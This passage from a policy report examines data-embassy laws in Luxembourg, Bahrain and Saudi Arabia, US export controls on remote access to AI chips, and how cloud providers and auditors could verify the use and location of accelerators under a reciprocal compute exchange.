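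Parts of the text are poorly suited to AI. It covers data that the Republic of Estonia stores itself, on equipment it owns. A laboratory's weights on a cloud company's accelerators would meet neither condition, so a state that wanted the same protection for its companies would have to rewrite the definitions. One advantage of state ownership, however, is that an American prosecutor has no obvious provider to serve with a warrant, because no American cloud company holds the data.

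### Host laws in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia

Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Negotiating a treaty for each guest country is slow, so Bahrain passed a domestic law in November 2018 instead. *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018), available in an unofficial English translation from Bahrain's Ministry of Legal Affairs, lets foreign customers keep their home country's law when they use Bahraini cloud data centres. The customer's home courts and authorities have exclusive jurisdiction over its content. They can order the provider to preserve or disclose that content, and Bahrain's judges and Attorney General must enforce a final order if the foreign authority asks.

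The Bahraini law defines content to include "computational results" that a customer derives from the service, which would presumably cover the weights of a model trained in Bahrain. This makes the law better suited to AI than the Luxembourg treaty, even though Bahrain passed it before the present demand for accelerators.

Bahrain gives up much less than Luxembourg, though. Its law does not forbid entering the building or seizing the machines. The provider must send the Attorney General a copy of every foreign order it receives, so Bahrain knows what other governments demand. The privilege applies only to states and data centres that the Council of Ministers has designated. (The statute gives this decision to the Council, although the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes the approvals as coming from individual providers.) The Council can also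 withdraw a designation, after which the protection lasts another 120 days.

The law gives jurisdiction to the state where the customer is "domiciled, constituted or established". A multinational company may be domiciled in one country and established in another, so two governments could each claim exclusive jurisdiction over one model. The law also does not stop the provider's home state from using the CLOUD Act or its equivalent.

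Saudi Arabia has proposed a broader scheme. Its regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, opened a consultation on a Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and closed it a month later, as CST (2025) announced. A hub is a data centre, or a separate and clearly marked part of one, and there are three types:

- A foreign government uses a private hub exclusively for its own data and services. A bilateral agreement sets the immunities of its staff, premises, communications, data and technology.
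- In an extended hub, a foreign company serves its customers under the guest state's law. The guest state signs a bilateral agreement and guarantees that the company complies.
- In a virtual hub, a provider designates a foreign country's law for a customer's content. It can choose only a country where that customer is domiciled or incorporated.

This summary follows Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), the draft law appeals to multinationals because they could keep working under rules they already know.

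Saudi Arabia would keep the power to act against content in a virtual hub that it "reasonably considers" could constitute a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state. It could also end any arrangement to protect its safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ceased. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) adds that local authorities could intervene in private hubs during emergencies, and in extended hubs too unless the parties agreed otherwise. The two law firms differ on how long protection would continue after termination. Pinsent Masons describes at least 120 days for all hubs, whereas Al Tamimi & Company applies the 120 days to virtual hubs and leaves the period for the others to the bilateral agreement. A guest should settle the period in its own agreement rather than rely on either summary.

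The Saudi law still appears to be a draft. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* states that it has not been enacted, and the World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026. The last step recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation on draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) is the end of the consultation. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (July 2026) offers weaker evidence: its key takeaways name a series of new Saudi AI policies and drafts but not this one. Anyone signing a contract that depends on a Saudi hub's immunities should first check that a law or treaty actually grants them.

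| Arrangement | Whose law governs the content | What the host may still do | Protection after notice or termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia–Luxembourg treaty | The data are Estonian state archives, but the treaty does not apply Estonian law to the site | Enter with approval, which it may presume in an emergency | 24 months |
| Bahrain's law | The customer's home state | Enter the building and seize machines under ordinary law | 120 days |
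| Saudi private hub (draft) | The guest state | Intervene in an emergency | The agreed period, or at least 120 days; summaries differ |
| Saudi extended hub (draft) | The guest state | The same, unless the parties agree otherwise | As for a private hub |
| Saudi virtual hub (draft) | The customer's home state | Act against harmful content | 120 days or longer |

### The UAE's offers and a common framework

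In February 2025, the UAE and France announced plans for virtual data embassies in both countries, alongside a large AI campus in France. The UAE's AI cooperation with Italy has included the same idea. Such an arrangement could be reciprocal, with each state both host and guest, which would give each a reason not to demand immunities abroad that it would refuse to grant at home. But a guest would still need a treaty or statute that binds the host's courts and police, because an announcement gives no legal protection from searches.

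The same caution applies to G42's offer, in January 2026, to provide digital embassies to other governments. A company can promise to isolate a customer's machines, encrypt its data and contest official demands, but it can't exempt a building from local law. A government considering the offer should therefore seek a signed agreement with the UAE as well as with G42. If an American company operates any of the machines, the government should also ask how that company would respond to a US warrant.

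The World Economic Forum has tried to make such agreements easier to negotiate. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026), Malaysia's digital minister told a session at the Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026 that limited water and energy constrain data centre construction, and participants discussed a Vienna-style convention for digital embassies. In May the Forum and the consulting firm Bain published a voluntary framework that organises negotiations around political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules.

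Several of the Forum's recommendations would help with monitoring. The parties should log every request the host or a third party makes for access. An independent body, such as a joint commission, should regularly review operating data and audit results. Operators should commission independent audits and safety evaluations suited to the sensitivity of the work. The Forum also warns that poor observation can defeat protections that are strong on paper.

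It focuses mainly, though, on assuring the guest that it remains in control. The recommended safeguards include end-to-end encryption with no keys held by an intermediary, so an auditor would have to rely on what the guest chose to reveal. The framework gives inspectors acting for other countries no right of entry.

### What immunity does to inspection

The Luxembourg treaty forbids Estonia to use the premises in ways that conflict with the treaty's purpose or with international law. If the two states later joined an agreement limiting large training runs, an illegal run in the data centre would break this rule. Luxembourg couldn't enter the building to check, though it could measure the electricity going in. It probably couldn't study the network traffic closely, because of the ban on restricting the centre's communications or compromising their confidentiality.

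Luxembourg could take the dispute to arbitration, but the process is slow. If the sides fail to appoint a tribunal, either side must wait three months from the request before asking the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointments. That wait is reasonable for a dispute over registers, but in 90 days the 20,000 accelerators in the sample agreement would perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the European threshold. During a 24-month notice period, they could finish five runs of 10^26 FLOP. Even Bahrain's 120-day notice period would allow 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

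Bahrain's law leaves more room for oversight. The host's inspectors can still enter and count machines. The law defines content as what the customer transfers to the provider and the results the customer derives, so the provider's own records of power and machine hours probably remain under Bahraini law. The host can therefore learn how much computing took place. The guest's state can order disclosure of what the computing was for, but it may not want to.

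Saudi Arabia's extended hub deals with part of that problem by making the guest state responsible for its operator's compliance. To enforce that compliance, the guest state's AI regulator would need authority under its own law to supervise computing abroad, Saudi permission to work in the country, and staff to send. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, suggests that European rules such as the AI Act could apply in a Saudi hub without complex procedures. An agreement would still have to name the official who may enter and inspect the building. The International Space Station's partners avoided some of this uncertainty because each kept jurisdiction over the modules it registered.

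### An inspection exception

The guest mainly fears that the host will seize its machines, copy its models or use a search as a pretext for pressure. An overseer needs the answers to a few questions about how the guest uses the compute. These aims are compatible if the agreement keeps the immunity and allows one limited kind of visit. In plain words, the clause might read:

1. The host may not search or seize the site, its machines or its data. Inspections under this clause are an exception to the ban on entry, but not to the ban on seizure.
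2. The exception applies to any site with 1,585 or more accelerators, and to a smaller site if its machines take part in a training run elsewhere.
3. Inspectors whom both states have approved may enter on three days' notice. The guest may send an observer, whose absence does not delay the visit. Once notice arrives, the guest and the provider must preserve all logs.
4. The inspectors may establish how many accelerators the site has, who uses them, and whether any training run has passed the agreed limit. They may examine the machines, power records and logs of machine hours. They may not read or copy weights, training data or users' requests.
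5. The inspectors report to both states, and to the other members of any AI agreement that covers the site, whether the evidence is consistent with the declared use, inconsistent with it, or inconclusive. No state may use the findings in a prosecution, a tax case or a commercial dispute.
6. If the guest objects, an arbitrator whom both states chose in advance rules within ten days. If the guest defies the ruling, the inspectors report a breach.

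The size limit lets a government keep its registers under complete immunity, since a cluster of fewer than 1,585 of the sample agreement's accelerators can't reach 10^26 FLOP in five years by itself. The parties would have to lower the limit as algorithms improve. The deadlines also follow from the machines' speed. If a guest began a run on the day it received notice and contested the visit, it would have 13 days, enough for about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. A run already in progress could pass the threshold within those 13 days.

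The clause binds only the states that sign it, so an American court could still order an American provider to hand over records made for an inspection. The inspectors should therefore keep those records themselves, under the immunity that states commonly grant to international organisations.

A guest will object that logs are revealing even if nobody reads the weights. A competitor may be able to infer from the timing and size of a run when a new model is due, and an inspector might work for the host's intelligence service. The right to reject individual inspectors and the short form of the report reduce these risks but don't remove them. The guest may also fear that the host will widen the exception later by declaring emergencies or adding questions, so the host and guest should both have to sign any change to the list.

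State B has a more serious complaint, because the clause opens 20,000 accelerators on each side to inspection, which is half of B's compute but only 4 percent of A's. State A could keep its most sensitive training at home, on the 480,000 accelerators that the clause doesn't cover. If the purpose is to verify limits on training, B could fairly insist that A accept the same inspections at its large domestic sites. Otherwise, A would learn much more from the inspections than B would.

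The host has different objections. It would have foreign inspectors on its soil and could ask only the agreed questions, even if it suspected a crime unrelated to training limits. It could keep its ordinary powers over fire, electricity and building safety outside the immunity, and refer other suspicions to the guest's state. The host would still give up real authority, and should expect something in return.

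A host that wants investment may also worry that guests will choose a country with no inspection clause. Saudi Arabia, for example, proposed its hubs to attract data centres, and a strict clause would make the hubs less attractive unless Bahrain and the UAE adopted it too. The World Economic Forum's framework would be a natural place for a common clause, but it is voluntary, so a host that left the clause out would lose nothing unless guests or chip suppliers insisted on it.

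## Meeting export controls

Countries that supply chips can impose conditions that a voluntary framework can't, and the United States is best placed to do this. Almost every advanced accelerator depends on American technology, and many countries can't lawfully receive one without an American licence. Two countries that exchange compute may therefore need American permission even if neither is the United States.

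Export controls raise the questions of whether the chips are controlled, where they may be located, who may own them, who may use them from abroad, and whether a foreign user may transfer its share of the compute to someone else. The US government has changed its rules on these questions several times since January 2025, so a five-year exchange will probably outlast the current rules.

### Which chips need a licence

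American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), a measure that dates from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An accelerator in the sample agreement performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 16,000. The main control on data-centre chips starts at a TPP of 4,800. Even Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is just above that threshold, so almost any accelerator worth exchanging is controlled.

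Buying chips from a foreign factory seldom avoids American export controls, because they also cover chips that foreign companies make with American software or equipment. Morrison Foerster note that the rule of November 2026 keeps this worldwide reach. Exporters can often use an exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts, but not under the new control on data centres.

Controlled chips can still be exported if the licensing agency approves. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of some sales to China, including sales of Nvidia's H200.

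### Where the machines stand and who owns them

The November rule restores licence requirements for several groups of countries that the United States regards as security risks. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think buyers are unusually likely to divert chips. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need a licence in those five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

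An American cloud company could therefore install 20,000 accelerators in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one to do the same. If State B were one of the five countries, it would have a strong reason to choose an American provider for the machines that State A uses. But that provider would be subject to American warrants under the CLOUD Act, so the easiest way to meet export controls would make the conflict of laws worse.

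Ownership depends on who ultimately controls the company. BIS already required a licence to supply advanced chips to restricted companies, meaning those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese group therefore can't avoid the requirement by registering a subsidiary in Norway.

### How renting stayed outside the rules

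Until November 2026, a restricted company that couldn't buy the chips could often rent them. In the best-known case, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An American server maker, Aivres, sold the servers containing the chips to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat for about $100 million, and Indosat rented out the computing power. No chip went to China or to a Chinese owner, and shipping the servers to Indonesia did not then require a licence.

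INF Tech received only computing, which BIS did not regard as an export. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the agency concluded that a company providing computing capacity is not the exporter of data that a customer creates on its machines and downloads. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains how two later opinions built on this. In 2011 BIS decided that a cloud provider didn't need special licences for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it decided that customers who use software online without downloading it haven't received an export. BIS wrote these opinions in response to particular companies' questions about ordinary business computing, years before anyone rented thousands of accelerators to train a model.

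Export controls always covered some remote access. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) points out that giving a foreigner remote access to controlled technology, such as restricted designs, can itself be an export. Americans who assist certain foreign projects may also need a licence. But a Chinese company that brought its own code and data to a foreign data centre could usually avoid both restrictions.

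### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence for chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives a restricted company "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly. It does not treat every rental as an export. The threshold is 12 million TPP, which equals 750 of the sample agreement's accelerators at 16,000 TPP each. A Blackwell chip has a TPP of roughly 40,000, so INF Tech's 2,300 would total about 92 million, more than seven times the threshold.

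The threshold is low compared with the training limits in AI law. A guest with 750 accelerators would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. However, TPP measures the speed of the machines rather than the total computing they do. A customer that rents 700 accelerators for five years stays under the threshold, even though it does about 18 times as much computing as a customer that exceeds the threshold by renting 10,000 for a week.

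It is also unclear whether a provider should count its customers separately or together. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 accelerators in one building. Each has 6.4 million TPP, and together they have 12.8 million. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer, but the threshold is an "aggregate". A careful provider would add them together until BIS clarifies the rule. Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider commenting on the threshold and how computing power is added up before the consultation closes on 19 January 2027. They also note that the count covers linked data centres, which share work over a network as one system, so a provider can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's machines among them.

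The most important provision for a reciprocal exchange concerns changes of use. If a data centre received its chips lawfully and later starts serving a restricted company above the threshold, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must obtain a licence. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. These systems run on the same accelerators as other AI, so a provider that relies on the exemption needs a way to tell what its customer is running, which is difficult without technical checks.

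The rule also puts pressure on host governments. Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A host that treated a foreign guest's customers as a private matter now has a reason to find out who they are.

The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judges that the rule narrows the old exception for cloud computing without ending it. The rule's effect on past rentals is disputed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of those rentals "significant but contestable", so a provider that relied on the old opinions can't assume it is safe. Early guidance may be hard to get, because BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes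 a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote use without having to show that anyone had exported or transferred a chip. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

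Under the House definition, as reproduced by Latham & Watkins, remote access occurs when a foreign person uses an item under American jurisdiction through a network from a different location. The access must be on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill wouldn't by itself restrict any particular customer, because BIS would still have to write regulations that set out which items and users need a licence.

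The Senate's companion bill is narrower in three ways. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, the detailed American list of sensitive goods and technology. It applies only to governments, companies and others connected with China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. And it covers only infrastructure as a service, in which a customer rents basic computing resources and installs its own software.

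*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues mainly against this last limit. A customer can also train a model on a managed platform, where the provider supplies the training software and maintains the machines. Under the Senate text, BIS could not control this kind of rental, even if the customer used the same accelerators for the same training run as in a rental that BIS could control. IAPS recommends that the Senate extend the bill to managed platforms but still cover only listed items.

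The House text may instead be too broad. It appears to cover the online use of finished software, including requests to an American AI model. IAPS thinks this might be useful if Congress set clear limits, because the government relied on powers poorly suited to AI models when it restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The two bills would affect a compute exchange very differently. The House bill would let BIS regulate State B's laboratories even if B were an American ally, while the Senate bill would cover them only if they had a connection to one of the named countries.

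The Act would still matter after the November rule, which applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad and so doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents machines inside the United States. The Act would cover such rentals and give controls on foreign rentals a firmer legal basis. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

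In late July, Freshfields said the Senate bill was still awaiting a vote and suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. The Act still appears to be pending in December 2026. Anyone drafting an exchange now should check the final defence bill and provide for the possibility that remote use will need its own licence.

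### Attempts to tie access to conditions

American officials have also sought security commitments in return for chips. In 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a way to approve foreign data centres in advance. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, a data centre that met strict physical and cybersecurity requirements could receive chips under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences. This gave operators faster deliveries and let the United States check security conditions before the chips arrived.

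BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last days, would have extended this approach to the whole world. It divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could receive chips with few restrictions, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could receive almost none. Most other countries were in the middle tier, which capped each country at about 50,000 H100-class accelerators through 2027. Companies could exceed the cap by meeting security standards, and a government could double it by aligning its own controls with those of the United States. The framework also introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

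Under this framework, State B's 40,000 accelerators would have brought it close to the cap if it were in the middle tier. An exchange with a top-tier State A would have appealed to B because the 20,000 machines it used there would probably not have counted against its cap. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

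A draft rule that became public in March 2026 would have tied American approval for orders of 200,000 chips to talks between governments and investment in the United States. This would have made the bargain with the UAE a general policy. The administration withdrew the draft, so no published rule sets how much investment other governments must offer for a given number of chips. An exchange the size of the sample agreement would have been far below the 200,000-chip threshold.

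The UAE has meanwhile obtained better terms than either plan offered it. In July 2026 the United States gave it the status of Country Group A:5, which includes Japan and most NATO members. This change ended the licence requirement for G42 and the UAE government. Washington can still withdraw the status, but that would be much more public and hostile than delaying one shipment.

A country's A:5 status doesn't determine who may use the machines there. The November rule applies to data centres "wherever located", so an Abu Dhabi operator that rented more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company would still need a licence. American control has moved from chip deliveries to the choice of customers, which is harder for the US government to observe.

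### China's controls on models

A guest may also need its own government's permission to take its technology abroad. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not giving foreigners access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

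A Chinese developer that served a restricted model to customers in Jakarta from machines in China would therefore need no permission under the draft. If it copied the model to machines in Jakarta, it would need a Chinese licence for the model, and the data centre might need an American one for the chips. Together, these rules encourage Chinese developers to keep their best models at home. This would reduce the number of Chinese guests abroad but also leave foreign hosts with less to observe.

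BIS abolished its category for model weights in November, just after China had proposed controls on models. China would not restrict remote use of its models, while the United States has begun to restrict remote use of its chips. An exchange between an American and a Chinese party would have to comply with both countries' rules, and a change in either could stop it.

### Whether licensed exchanges strengthen control

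Supporters of licensed exchange can cite the INF Tech case, in which no step required a licence, so nobody had to tell BIS who would use the chips or for what. A licence can require the provider to name its customers, keep records, meet security standards and report changes, and BIS can make later deliveries depend on compliance. If BIS refuses a licence, it gets none of this information and has no access to cut off later.

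These advantages depend on the information reaching someone who can act on it. The monthly reports for the five diversion-risk countries go to the American government, not to the host state or any international body. Providers may also notice suspicious use and hesitate to report it. In June 2026 Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to the news agency IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports would help, but a provider has a commercial reason not to report its largest customer. An exchange agreement could make reporting compulsory and send copies to both governments.

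The case against reciprocal rights is that they make export licences harder to refuse. An ordinary applicant has no claim to the chips, but a state that has already built a data centre, invested abroad or opened its own machines to the other side will regard a refusal as a breach of the bargain. It may retaliate, and companies that depend on the exchange will lobby on its behalf. Under the reported terms, American companies would use most of the chips in the UAE, so punishing the UAE for tolerating evasion of export controls could disrupt the work of American cloud companies.

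Resale adds to the difficulty. A company that resells access to rented machines knows its own customers but may not know their customers. The November rule covers indirect access and requires data centres to investigate ownership, but someone still has to trace the chain of resale. A reciprocal agreement that lets the guest use its share of compute freely adds another intermediary, which may be a government that doesn't want foreign officials examining its clients.

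The UAE's experience supports parts of both arguments. The promise of chips gave Washington influence over investment and over which companies could use the campus. But as the relationship deepened, Washington gave up individual licences and so lost a regular opportunity to ask questions. Licensed exchange strengthens export control only if the exporting state keeps its records and its right to refuse after the other state has become an important partner. The agreement should therefore state that a refusal on export control grounds is not a breach, and that the other state may not suspend its own contribution in response.

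### When a third company wants part of the share

Suppose a company from a third state, State C, asks B for a year's use of 5,000 of the 20,000 accelerators available to B in A. B is tempted because the rent would be about $88 million, at an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour. The request might at first seem a private matter between B and the company, since nothing would cross a border and the provider in A would still own the machines.

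The chips, however, are still controlled. The new user would have 5,000 × 16,000 = 80 million TPP, more than six times the American threshold. Whether the arrangement needs a licence depends on who the company is and what it does. The table assumes that the chips are subject to American rules and that A is outside the United States.

| The company that asks | Licence under the November rule? | What A still needs to know |
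|---|---|---|
| Based in an unrestricted country, with no restricted parent | No | Whether it will serve restricted customers of its own |
| Registered in an unrestricted country, with an ultimate parent in China | Yes | How the parent will use the machines |
| Based in China, and reduces its request to 700 accelerators | Probably not, if it is the only restricted customer | How much other restricted companies use at the same site and linked sites |
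| A Chinese online shop that wants 5,000 for product recommendations | No | Whether the jobs really are recommendations |

If a licence is necessary, the rule could require the machines' owner, their operator or B, as the party making the transfer, to obtain it. The agreement should name the responsible party. It should also prevent the company from starting work before BIS decides, since 5,000 accelerators could reach 10^25 FLOP in 58 days.

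B should need A's written consent before passing on any machines, even when American law wouldn't require a licence. B would have to identify the company receiving them, its ultimate parent and any customers it will give computing power to. The company would have to accept the same records and inspections as B and could not sublet. The consent should end automatically if the company changes owners, because a takeover by a restricted group could immediately turn a lawful use into an unlicensed one. If A or BIS refuses, B would keep the 5,000 accelerators for its own work but receive no compensation for the lost rent.

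B will want the same veto over the 20,000 accelerators that A uses on B's territory. The two rights are formally equal, but A can refuse B's client with little risk, because B could retaliate against only 4 percent of A's compute, while A could retaliate against half of B's. A company that expects a refusal from A might therefore ask A for part of A's share in B instead, and leave A to press B for consent. The ban on retaliation protects B more than A, so B should insist on it before the exchange begins, while all its machines are still at home.

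## Monitoring what a guest runs

A ban on subletting does little unless someone can tell who is using the machines. Under the sample agreement, the provider does most of this checking. The idea that cloud companies could do such work for governments comes largely from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that providers secure the machines, keep records of who uses compute, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce the rules by refusing service. Airlines and banks already have similar duties. Airlines check passengers' identities and can deny boarding, and banks report suspicious payments.

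### What the provider can learn

Suppose a laboratory from State B asks the provider in State A for all 20,000 accelerators. The provider first learns who the customer claims to be by looking at its registration papers, its payment details and the network addresses its staff log in from. A determined customer can falsify much of this. But few customers rent at this scale, so the provider can check each one as thoroughly as a bank checks a risky client, for example by commissioning a report on the people who ultimately own the company.

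The provider learns more from the reservation. To bill the laboratory, it needs to know the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours reserved, and the laboratory can hardly falsify any of these. The provider can use them to calculate the most computing the laboratory could have done.

Once a job starts, power meters and network switches give clues about what kind of work it is. According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run keeps thousands of chips at a fairly steady load, with regular traffic among them and little to the internet. Inference needs a constant flow of requests and answers, and its load usually rises and falls with users' habits. Some providers also read counters on the chips, which show how busy the processors and memory are.

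| Information | What it shows | Does the provider need to see the guest's code or data? | How a guest could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who the customer claims to be | No | A false identity or a front company |
| Reservations and bills | The most computing the customer could have done | No | Hard to falsify, but the guest can rent elsewhere too |
| Power use and network traffic | How hard the machines work, and which ones work together | No | Changing the pattern of the job, probably at a cost in speed |
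| Counters on the chips | A closer estimate of the operations performed | No, though the readings may reveal something about the data | The same |
| Code, training data and settings | What the model is and what it learned from | Yes | Providers normally can't inspect these at all |

Software can sort jobs by these patterns. In one test that Heim and colleagues cite, researchers distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, using a collection of more than 3,000 jobs. The researchers mostly ran these jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, so real customers' jobs would be harder to classify.

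Even with a 5 percent error rate, most reports to the regulator would be false alarms. If a provider screened 1,000 jobs a year, of which 10 were large training runs, and the software misjudged 5 percent of each kind, it would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six reports would be wrong. The provider can avoid most of these false alarms by looking only at customers with thousands of linked chips, asking what they are doing, and using the software to check their answers.

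The signs of training are also changing. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to build their best models. In this method, the model produces many answers and the developer adjusts its weights according to how good they are. Producing the answers is inference, so for much of the time a run may look like ordinary service to customers. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognise large-scale inference and pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data), but they were less definite about the later stages of training.

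### Turning machine hours into FLOP

To estimate how much computing a guest did, the provider multiplies the number of accelerators by their peak speed, the share of that peak in use, and the number of seconds. Over 90 days the 20,000 accelerators in the sample agreement perform:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate of 145 days for a 10^26 FLOP run assumes 40 percent utilization, which is the least certain number in the calculation. At 34 percent, a figure that Heim and colleagues use in an example, the run would take 170 days, and at 50 percent it would take 116. A provider that knows only the machine hours can be sure of little more than that the guest didn't reach 10^26 FLOP before day 58, which is how long the run would take if every chip ran at its peak throughout.

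An agreement should therefore state which percentage applies when the provider has no measurement. Otherwise the guest will argue for a low figure and an overseer for a high one, and they could disagree by almost two months about when a report was due.

### Ten checks on chips, users and uses

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most practical list of checks so far, describing ten that the United States could introduce within about a year. Six concern where the chips are, two who gets them, and two what users do with them.

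| Check | Who would perform it | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Location* | | | |
| Tracing export documents | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Auditor or BIS | High | Cost; dummy equipment |
| Inspection through fixed cameras | Auditor or BIS | Medium | Synthetic video |
| Video tour that an auditor directs | Auditor or BIS, with the site's staff holding the camera | Medium | Staged scenes |
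| Random requests to send in a chip | Auditor or BIS picks the chip, and its user ships it | High | Swapped serial numbers |
| Timing a chip's replies | Chipmaker builds the system; exporter or user starts the check | High | Doesn't work before installation; rerouted traffic |
| *User* | | | |
| Deeper customer checks | Exporter, auditor or approved screening service | Medium | Hidden owners |
| Audit of those checks | Auditor, with review by BIS | Medium | Exporters that leave out customers |
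| *Use* | | | |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Auditor | Low | Front companies |
| Audit of compute supplied to each customer | Provider calculates; auditor or BIS receives the report | Medium | Customers that use several providers |

The ratings are the two authors' judgement, not test results. "High" means that state-backed buyers, companies hiding behind shell firms, and brokers who resell chips would find a check difficult to evade. Exporters and private auditors would do much of the work because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, but no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

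Even a highly rated check can fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly fooled inspectors with replica servers that didn't work but carried copied labels and serial numbers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want the company to name its representatives in advance. On arrival, inspectors would check the credentials of the people they meet against that list and test that the equipment runs.

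Requesting chips at random avoids the cost of travel. BIS would choose serial numbers from a register, and the user would have a day or two to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If 1,000 of the 20,000 accelerators had disappeared, about 60 random requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Sending in 60 chips would not disrupt the cluster much. One American research centre had to replace 0.45 percent of such chips each year, and at that rate the provider would replace 90 of the 20,000 anyway.

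In the timing check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a four-millisecond round trip means the chip is probably within 400 kilometres of the server. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply. Making it seem nearer is harder, but an owner with unusually fast private lines might manage it if the check allows for ordinary internet delays. Nvidia is developing such a system.

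This is the only check for which Avellar and Grunewald give costs. The software would cost less than $1 million to write, and a network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. At the $2 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, 20,000 accelerators would rent for about $350 million a year. Even if this exchange paid for the whole network, the servers would cost less than 4 percent of one side's rent.

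However, the location checks reveal little about a remote guest. When INF Tech rented Blackwell chips in Jakarta, the chips were where the exporter had sent them and would presumably have passed all six checks. In a reciprocal exchange, each host already has the machines on its own soil, so location checks mainly reassure the state that supplied the chips. The host learns more from the checks on users and uses.

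Some checks on users are already compulsory. Since January 2026, BIS has required exporters of H200-class chips to China or Macau to describe how the recipient screens its customers. They must also list any remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent company has its headquarters there. Exporters submit this information with the licence application, so it covers intended users, and BIS can't use it to see who is logged in a year later.

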